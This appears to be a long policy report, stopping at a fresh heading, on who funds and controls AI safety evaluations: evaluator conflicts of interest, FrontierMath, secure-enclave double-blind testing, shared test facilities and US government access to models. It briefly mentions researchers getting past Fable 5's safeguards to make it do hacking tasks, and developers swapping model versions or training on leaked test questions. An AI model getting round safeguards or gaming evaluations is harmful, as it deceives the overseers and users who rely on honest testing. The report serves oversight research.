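Anthropic says it is paying Accenture's Faculty directly because the work is important and urgent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. These figures are not Faculty's fee, which neither company has published.

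The arrangement is not exclusive. Accenture will do similar work for other developers, and Anthropic plans to try different evaluators and funding arrangements until pooled or public money exists, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. More clients would make Faculty less dependent on Anthropic, though Anthropic is the only client it has announced at the start.

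Accenture's business ties to Anthropic are probably a bigger problem than the fee. According to Stanciuc, Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude and the two companies would develop products for Accenture's clients. Accenture therefore makes money when businesses trust Claude, and its evaluators could damage that trust. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict.

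Koivula and Tlaie cite the obvious precedent of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. The comparison is unfair to Faculty, which has not yet reported anything, but the structure is the same. An audit firm can more easily afford to lose an audit fee than a much larger consulting relationship.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), a public letter from researchers, came out in September on the day Anthropic announced the deal. It says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, and that evaluators' funding should continue even if their findings are unflattering. Faculty's arrangement fails the first condition, and there is no public assurance that it meets the second. Anthropic could improve the arrangement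 cheaply by committing the money for a fixed term, say three years, with no right to cancel because of what Faculty reports. Accenture would still have its other business with Claude, which only Accenture could give up.

### FrontierMath

The best-documented case of a developer's money causing trouble involves FrontierMath, a mathematics test released in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch wrote the problems with more than 60 mathematicians. They were original and very hard, and the models of the time solved under 2% of them. Epoch kept the problems private so that developers could not train on them.

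On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a math benchmark made by Epoch. That day, Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI, and some of the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark had not known that OpenAI was paying for it.

A post on the forum LessWrong brought this to wider attention in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also confirmed that OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on them.

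Epoch gave further details later that month in *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025). OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was preparing a holdout set of 50, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the answers. The holdout was not ready when OpenAI announced the o3 score, so nobody outside OpenAI could yet use it to check the result.

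When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better tools around the model or a different subset of the problems, and the public o3 was also a different model from the one tested in December. But any of these explanations would have been easier to accept if OpenAI had not owned the benchmark.

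Afterwards, Epoch promised to tell contributors at the outset who was funding a project, who would have access to the data and how they might use it. It also ran its own tests of new models and published the scores. When it added a harder tier of problems in 2025, it disclosed OpenAI's funding and access and again withheld some of the problems.

The holdout is the most useful of these changes, but 50 problems can reveal only a large discrepancy. A model that can really solve 25% of such problems will usually get between 7 and 18 of them right. If it had memorised answers and could really solve only 5%, it would get two or three right, and Epoch would notice. If it could really solve 18%, it would get about nine right, and Epoch could not tell that from bad luck.

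OpenAI had a legitimate reason to pay for a hard test, and Epoch might not have been able to build FrontierMath without the money. The problem was that OpenAI also got access to the questions and control over when Epoch could disclose the relationship. If the grant had been disclosed, the contributors could have judged it for themselves.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum set up the AI Safety Fund, the closest thing AI has had to a pooled industry fund, and announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

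At first, the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, administered the fund with advice from a committee of outside experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience. Meridian closed in 2025, and the Forum took over management. Later that year the Forum announced 11 more grants worth a little over $5 million in total. The developers pay for and govern the Forum, so the fund is now less independent than it was at the start.

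The fund pays for research, including research into better evaluations, but doesn't commission audits of particular companies. A researcher with a grant still has to ask a developer for any access beyond the public product. The fund is also small. METR alone raised about seven times the fund's founding sum in half a year. In September, Anthropic, one of the fund's founders, was still describing pooled money for evaluators as something for the future, which suggests the fund has done little to settle who pays for evaluations.

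### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence about who should pay an auditor comes from an experiment on factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and traditionally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

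The researchers put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the new rules. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

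Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as we would expect if they had been made up.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more honestly under the new one, so their skill and personal honesty can't explain the difference. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The regulator later adopted random assignment.

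The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't cleanly show how much each contributed. Random assignment or the fear of being caught may have mattered most. If engineers recheck one reading in five, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

### How far Gujarat's rules would work for AI

Paying from a central pool carries over easily to AI evaluations, and rechecking carries over fairly well. A second evaluator could regrade a fifth of the transcripts without seeing the first evaluator's scores, if the contract lets someone keep the transcripts. Disagreements would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where a smokestack reading can be plainly wrong, but large gaps between the scores would still show up.

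Random assignment is the hard part because it needs interchangeable evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work in specialised safety evaluation of frontier AI, mostly at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. These groups also specialise, so there might be only one qualified candidate for a given subject. An evaluator new to a company would also spend much of a short assignment learning how its systems work.

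As a compromise, an independent body could shortlist three qualified evaluators, let the developer reject one for a stated reason, and choose between the other two at random. The developer could then exclude an evaluator it believes would leak its secrets, without being able to choose the friendliest one. This would require three qualified evaluators to be available at the same time, which is hard to arrange at present.

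The audits in Gujarat were also required by law. A plant that disliked its auditor could not cancel the audit, and the regulator could penalise a plant for what an honest auditor found, which is probably why pollution fell. AI developers can still refuse an audit, but Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that will change this for some of them. From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If "commission" means that each developer hires and pays its own auditor, Illinois will start with the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

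### Whether evaluators are independent of the companies

Critics of the evaluators object to more than fees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum share many people and funders with the AI companies. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, the head of Guidelight, a Forum member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

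Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators drew on the same circle of money and staff. The argument is about public trust as much as actual bias, and Bak-Coleman doesn't identify any report that an evaluator softened. Bak-Coleman also made the map of connections with extensive help from AI and asks readers to point out errors. But because METR and Transluce have people in common, their agreement about a model is still weaker confirmation than agreement between two groups that don't.

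In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit. The essay appeared in mid-September, before METR and Anthropic had agreed on terms, but the terms they later agreed on don't cover friendships. METR could take people with close ties off a given assessment, though it has few staff to spare.

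In the most widely shared accusation, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately relies on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose charitable holdings include Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim but did not verify it. According to Protos, Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares. The head of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that Bass placed in the funding chain, said it did not receive the shares. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, appears on METR's public donor list, but the list is incomplete.

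A weaker version of the charge is easier to document. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. METR's donor list includes Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. METR usually replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which is consistent with its policy but does not address investors.

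It is hard to say which way such donors would push, if they push at all. An investor loses money if a harsh report hurts Anthropic's share price. But these donors also fund safety research because they think AI could be catastrophic, and an evaluator that went easy on Anthropic would be useless for that. The best evidence of METR's independence is its own work, such as its November finding that Anthropic had understated how much its research had accelerated. One unwelcome finding can't rule out softer wording elsewhere, but a captured evaluator would be unlikely to report it.

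METR also has a written test for conflicts of interest, which Bak-Coleman quotes. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if every detail of the conflict were published. The standard is sensible, but METR applies it to itself. An outside panel could apply the same test and publish its answer.

Evaluators can't avoid hiring some people from AI companies. Most people who know how frontier models are trained learned it by working at those companies, and an evaluator that excluded them all would miss things. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people moving in either direction and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time, so new hires may have a direct stake in the company they will examine. Keeping these hires off that company's assessments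 until they have sold their shares would be a reasonable minimum.

None of these measures would answer Gyges's remaining objection, that Anthropic can revoke METR's role whenever it likes. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company operationally, but METR's embedded team works inside Anthropic with the company's permission. More donations would not change that, and so far neither does the White House accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the companies will do the hiring.

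## Shared compute and jointly owned test facilities

An auditor hired under that accord will probably run many of its tests on the developer's computers, as outside evaluators usually do now. Even if a contract forbids it, whoever controls the machines can read anything that passes through them unencrypted, which may be the model, the test questions or both.

### Whose machines run the test

Bucknall and colleagues say that a model's owner and its evaluator have a mutual privacy problem when each needs information that the other wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may need to study the model's weights, which the owner wants to protect. The owner may want to watch the testing to check that it stays within agreed limits, but this would reveal the evaluator's questions.

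Testing on the developer's servers protects the weights but exposes the questions, which can end up in later training data even if nobody intends to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Some evaluators therefore withhold their best questions. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set away from the company's API.

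A developer that hosts the test could also cheat deliberately. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and could substitute a different version of the model.

If the test runs on the evaluator's machines, the evaluator can hide its questions, but the developer has to hand over a copy of its model, a very expensive product that a thief could run anywhere. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. A neutral third party could host the test without new technology, but both sides would have to trust it, and one break-in could expose the model and the questions.

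| Where the test runs | Who could read the model | Who could read the questions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Developer | Developer and evaluator | The evaluator relies on a promise |
| Evaluator's servers | Developer and evaluator | Evaluator | The developer gives up a copy of the weights |
| Neutral host | Developer and host | Evaluator and host | Both sides must trust the host |
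| Secure enclave | Developer | Evaluator | Both sides must trust the chip and check the software |

Hiding the questions from the developer can also make an evaluation less thorough. After METR's predecessor tested an early Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators could get much of that benefit from deeper access to the model and better information about it. That is probably right for most tests, but it assumes the developer will provide both.

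### How an enclave keeps both secrets

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation its operator cannot read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature against the manufacturer's published certificates to confirm it came from a genuine chip. The chip creates a temporary key when an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

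Encryption doesn't protect the data if the software inside the enclave sends it out. The chip therefore hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the hashes. Before sending anything, each party compares these hashes with the ones it expects. If the software is open source and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can compute the expected hash themselves. The parties also include a new random number in each request so that the host can't reuse an old signed answer.

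This would be enough if each side could read all the code, but the code that runs a model and the evaluator's grading code can both contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues solve this by breaking the secret code into operations so basic that they reveal nothing, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Each side can black out parts of its code, and a program then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

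A complete test would go like this:

1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its questions and grading code.
2. One of them rents the enclave and starts it. The only extra power this gives the renter is the ability to switch it off.
3. Both ask for the signed hashes and check them.
4. If their code has to fit together, they exchange fake versions of the model and the questions to practise on.
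5. Each uploads its real material through an encrypted connection and reviews the other's partly blacked-out code.
6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed should receive them.
7. The enclave shuts down, and its memory becomes unreadable.

The choice of which results leave the enclave matters as much as the encryption. If the evaluator receives only a score, it can't use the model's replies for distillation, but it also can't defend a disputed finding. It could do both if it received the full replies.

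An enclave still requires trust that the host and the chip's manufacturer won't conspire, and that nobody will find a flaw in the chip. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves, for example by studying side effects of a computation such as its timing.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial that OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial used public material, so neither side risked exposing secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's questions.

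Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that. People reading and approving code took up the other 96% or so, even on a toy problem. The team also planned to judge the method by how long each organisation needed to get internal permission, but published no figure for this step, which may well have taken the longest.

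The secrecy was incomplete because the researcher running the test could see the model's architecture and Anthropic could read the code that fed questions to the model, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called enclaves the most promising technical option but said nobody yet knew whether they could handle larger models with billions of parameters.

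Google DeepMind announced a much more serious trial in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind on a proprietary, "frontier class" model. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the nonprofit AVERI tested it with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own questions about harmful content in a local context.

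According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the replies. AVERI's staff decrypted the replies and graded them. This protected the benchmark well, but it meant Google could learn what had gone wrong only if AVERI chose to explain.

The method seems to add little computing time. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5%, but they took the figure from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which makes the chip, rather than measuring it. They identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. They report neither the total cost nor any scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence that the method runs, but not of how safe the model is.

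Google also had more control than the design intends. Its proprietary software was too hard to rewrite using only open components, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running. Google therefore helped to certify that it couldn't see the questions, even though it had the most obvious interest in seeing them. There is no sign that Google abused this position, but the next pilot would be more convincing if it ran in another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft's.

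Model size is still a problem. Flash Lite ran on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many machines. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between those machines could leak details of the model. Google also risked less by using a light, inexpensive model than it would have with its flagship.

Even a perfect enclave would not show whether the model inside it is the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it, and eventually using a cryptographic proof to show that the tested and released versions match. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove which model was tested, and that the developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during training. Such proof would be more useful to an auditor than a secret benchmark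 alone, because it would also make it harder to swap in a safer model for the test.

### How shares of money become votes

Developers or governments that bought test machines together would need a voting rule. A common rule gives each partner votes in proportion to its contribution and requires a larger majority for important decisions.

If a decision needs a fraction q of the votes, a partner can block it alone when its share is greater than 1 − q. Suppose four partners contribute 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the money. The table labels each partner by its share.

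| Votes needed | Who can block alone | Smallest groups that can approve |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Nobody | 40 + 30, 40 + 20, or 30 + 20 + 10 |
| Two-thirds | 40 | 40 + 30, or 40 + 20 + 10 |
| 75% | 40 and 30 | 40 + 30 + 20, or 40 + 30 + 10 |
| All | Everyone | All four |

Under the two-thirds rule, the 40% partner has a veto because the others have only 60% between them. Raising the requirement to 75% gives the 30% partner a veto too. The 20% partner gets a poor deal under either rule because it pays twice as much as the 10% partner, but its extra share never changes the result of a vote.

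In a test facility, the partner with a veto might use it to stop a test of its own model. Excluding partners from votes about their own models would prevent this, but it can give another partner a veto. If the 40% partner sits out, the 30% partner holds half of the remaining votes, which is enough to block a decision under the two-thirds rule. It could then protect its largest competitor in return for the same favour later.

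It would probably work better for the charter to let a scheduled test go ahead unless two-thirds of the votes are cast to cancel it. No partner could then stop a test of its own model without an ally, and the partner with 40% of the votes could keep other tests from being cancelled. A blocking share favours whatever happens by default, so the partners should choose the default before they negotiate percentages.

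### Intelsat

Intelsat was a venture to build and run a single global satellite communications system. It had public voting rules, unlike the secret joint purchases of uranium that Britain and the United States began in 1944. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) sets out these rules in full.

The founders expected to spend $200 million. Each member had a fixed quota, which set its share of the cost, the satellites and the votes. The United States had 61%, or about $122 million of the cost. Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. The American member was a private corporation, Comsat, which also managed the system.

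A simple majority would have let Comsat decide everything. On major matters, including budgets, large contracts and launches, the agreement therefore required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points. This meant Comsat needed support from other members, such as Britain and France together. The other members held only 39% in total, so they could not approve any of these matters without Comsat. To block Comsat, they had to withhold more than 26.5 points, which took at least five countries.

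The agreement also lowered the margin from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the members couldn't agree within 60 days on certain decisions needed to get the first satellites working. This was still just above Britain's 8.4, so Comsat couldn't win with Britain's support alone. A similar rule at a test facility could stop one partner from delaying a test until after the model's release.

New members could join, but their combined original quotas could not exceed 17%. The other quotas shrank to make room, but even at that limit the United States would have kept slightly more than half.

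A permanent agreement replaced these terms in 1973. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, a member's votes depended on how much it used the satellites, mainly for international traffic. No seat on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other seats split any excess equally. The board appointed a director general to run the organisation in place of Comsat.

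The cap alone would not have removed the American veto, because a member with 40% of the votes could still block a two-thirds majority. The agreement therefore allowed an important decision to pass in either of two ways: with two-thirds of the weighted votes, cast by at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, regardless of their voting shares. If the board had 20 governors, 17 of them could overrule the largest member, which needed three allies to block a decision.

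Intelsat grew from 19 countries in 1964 to 109 in 1983. GAO, the congressional audit office, put Comsat's investment share at 19% in 1996, which was still the largest share but too small to block a two-thirds vote alone. Intelsat's success weakened the case for it. By the end of the 1990s, a US Senate report argued that satellite communications had become a competitive market and that no company in it should have the legal privileges of an organisation owned by governments.

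Intelsat is a good precedent for limiting a dominant partner, but its rule of basing votes on use would be a bad idea for AI testing. Intelsat gave more votes to countries that sent more telephone calls by satellite, and those countries had good reason to want the system to work. In AI testing, the same rule would give the most votes to the developer with the most models under test, which may have good reason to want fewer tests.

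### SEMATECH

SEMATECH is a closer match because its members were competing companies. Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Motorola, founded it in 1987 after losing much of their market to Japan. GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) puts the budget at about $200 million a year. The Defense Department contributed $100 million, and the companies had to provide at least half of the budget.

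A company's dues depended on its chip sales, or on its purchases if it made electronic equipment. Larger contributors could send more engineers, and in September 1989 each company had between 3 and 27 there. The engineers took what they learned back to their employers, so companies that contributed more learned more.

Companies in the SEMATECH semiconductor consortium committed to full funding for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. A similar rule would help an AI test facility, because a developer that disliked a result could not immediately withdraw its money. Unhappy members could still leave eventually, as LSI Logic and Micron did in 1992.

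A funder that can withhold next year's payment may have influence without a vote. The government was not a formal member of SEMATECH, and Congress had limited the Defense Department's power to change the research programme. But before releasing money in 1988, the department's research agency, DARPA, secured promises of a more detailed plan and at least 20% of spending outside SEMATECH.

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, mostly on a shared factory for developing manufacturing methods. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) reports that this changed in 1989, after a study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH cut its work on manufacturing methods and began paying suppliers to improve their machines. By 1991, about 48% of the budget was spent externally,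 and the shared factory was running at only about 60% of capacity.

The members made this change to save their suppliers, but it also moved them toward work that rivals could share more easily. A more reliable machine benefits every chip maker, whereas a company's production method is part of its advantage. GAO adds that once members began to talk, many discovered that they had been guarding similar secrets and struggling with the same problems. *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* describes a similar change across the industry. Before the mid-1980s, most silicon chip makers assumed that over half of what they knew was proprietary, but most later found that they could share over half of it.

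AI developers may likewise be overestimating their secrets, particularly about test methods. A shared facility could start with the equivalent of SEMATECH's machines, such as software for connecting models to tests. This software caused a lot of trouble in the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, and members could build it together without revealing how they train their models.

GAO thought SEMATECH had improved the industry's technological position and was on schedule to make advanced chips using only American equipment by the end of 1992. But this meant catching up with Japanese equipment, while the original aim had been to regain world leadership. Japanese factories also still had lower costs, because more of their chips met specifications. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* reports that the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow rejected GAO's favourable verdict. Federal support ended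 in the late 1990s, and members' dues funded the consortium until a university absorbed it in 2015.

The membership rules also left small companies out. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers that had not joined, and most said they couldn't afford the minimum dues of $1 million a year. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership with access to part of the programme. A shared AI test facility would face the same complaint from smaller developers, especially if customers came to expect its tests.

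SEMATECH is weaker evidence on whether rivals would report honestly on each other. Members lent it about 60% of its technical staff, usually for two years, and it promised not to hire them permanently without their employer's consent. This arrangement worked for improving machines, but in a test facility, an engineer due to return to OpenAI next year would have a conflict of interest in judging a model from OpenAI or from a rival such as Anthropic. The facility would need a larger share of permanent staff than SEMATECH had, which would cost more.

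### Current plans for shared test machines

The public plans closest to a shared facility involve software and cooperation between governments. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers' systems and other people's sensitive data, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April 2026 that the country would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Neither is a plan for jointly owned test machines. No group of developers or governments appears to have published voting or access terms for such a facility, though some may be discussing them privately.

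Enclaves may also make joint ownership less necessary. Singapore tested a Google model with secret questions without buying a share in a test facility. A government that mainly wants secrecy can rent an enclave for the length of a test and avoid the argument over votes. The case for pooling money is stronger for tests that need a large cluster for weeks, such as fine-tuning a frontier model to see how dangerous it could become. Enclaves haven't yet handled work on that scale.

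## Governments' access to models and power over their release

A government that rents an enclave still needs a developer to put a model in it. US agencies have mostly obtained models through voluntary agreements. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and developers have since had to consider what might happen if they refuse access.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

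The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which is usually less binding than a contract. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

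The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to fit its AI policy. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the agreements as covering every major American developer, though Meta was not included. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

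Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also provide for testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part. This access is valuable because government specialists can compare a model's advice on weapons with secret knowledge that private evaluators don't have.

Both announcements leave out most of the other terms, including how long CAISI gets before a launch, what it may keep, and whether a company can edit its findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Outsiders therefore know roughly how many evaluations CAISI has done, but not how many found a serious problem or delayed a launch.

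The Commerce Department took down the May announcement less than a week after publishing it. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. The deletion made the few published terms harder to find, though it doesn't by itself end the agreements.

CAISI's position is also insecure. Congress has not given it permanent legal standing, and Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days. Burns had given up Anthropic shares to take the post, the usual remedy for a financial conflict of interest, but White House officials were reportedly concerned about Burns's ties to the company, with which the administration was in a legal dispute.

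### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave the government a second route to unreleased models. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to measure how good models are at hacking, and its director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer pick together.

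The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 April and to everyone on 1 May, the government's access could begin as early as 2 March, 60 days before the public launch. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered only three would still be within the order's terms.

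The threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that was dangerous only because of its biological knowledge would not qualify, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. An earlier plan apparently called for a mandatory 90-day review, which the administration cut to a voluntary 30 days, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*.

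| Right | CAISI's agreements, as announced | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Covered models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them |
| Retention and use of data | Not stated | Confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, with details left to a later framework |
| Selection | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | The NSA's director decides which models are covered |
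| Publication | Not stated | Agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate"; no duty to publish |
| Release | No power mentioned | No authority to require a licence |
| Funding | Not stated | Existing agency budgets |
| Exit | Not stated, but participation is voluntary | Participation is voluntary |

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. This limit was probably legally necessary as well as a policy choice. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute to create such a system lawfully, and that the order invokes none.

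### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law. In a letter dated 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

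Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

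The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to carry out hacking tasks. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. It also said that other models already on the market could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico anonymously that the government had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified the response.

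The legal basis was doubtful too. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that a user has only potential access to a model's future answers, because they don't exist yet, and that the Commerce Department itself has said potential access doesn't count as an export. The department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the department had rescinded in May 2025.

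The models returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in late June the Commerce Department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the controls ended on 30 June and access resumed the next day.

By then Anthropic had made promises that went well beyond the original flaw. According to a letter from Lutnick quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, it had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models", and to report malicious activity. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* adds that government partners will get early access to models with new abilities in security-sensitive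 areas. Anthropic was badly placed to refuse these terms while its main product was off the market.

Anthropic might have accepted some of them anyway. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had argued that same month that the government should be able to block dangerous models based on outside assessments. But Amodei also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and no such protection existed in this episode.

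### The unpublished framework

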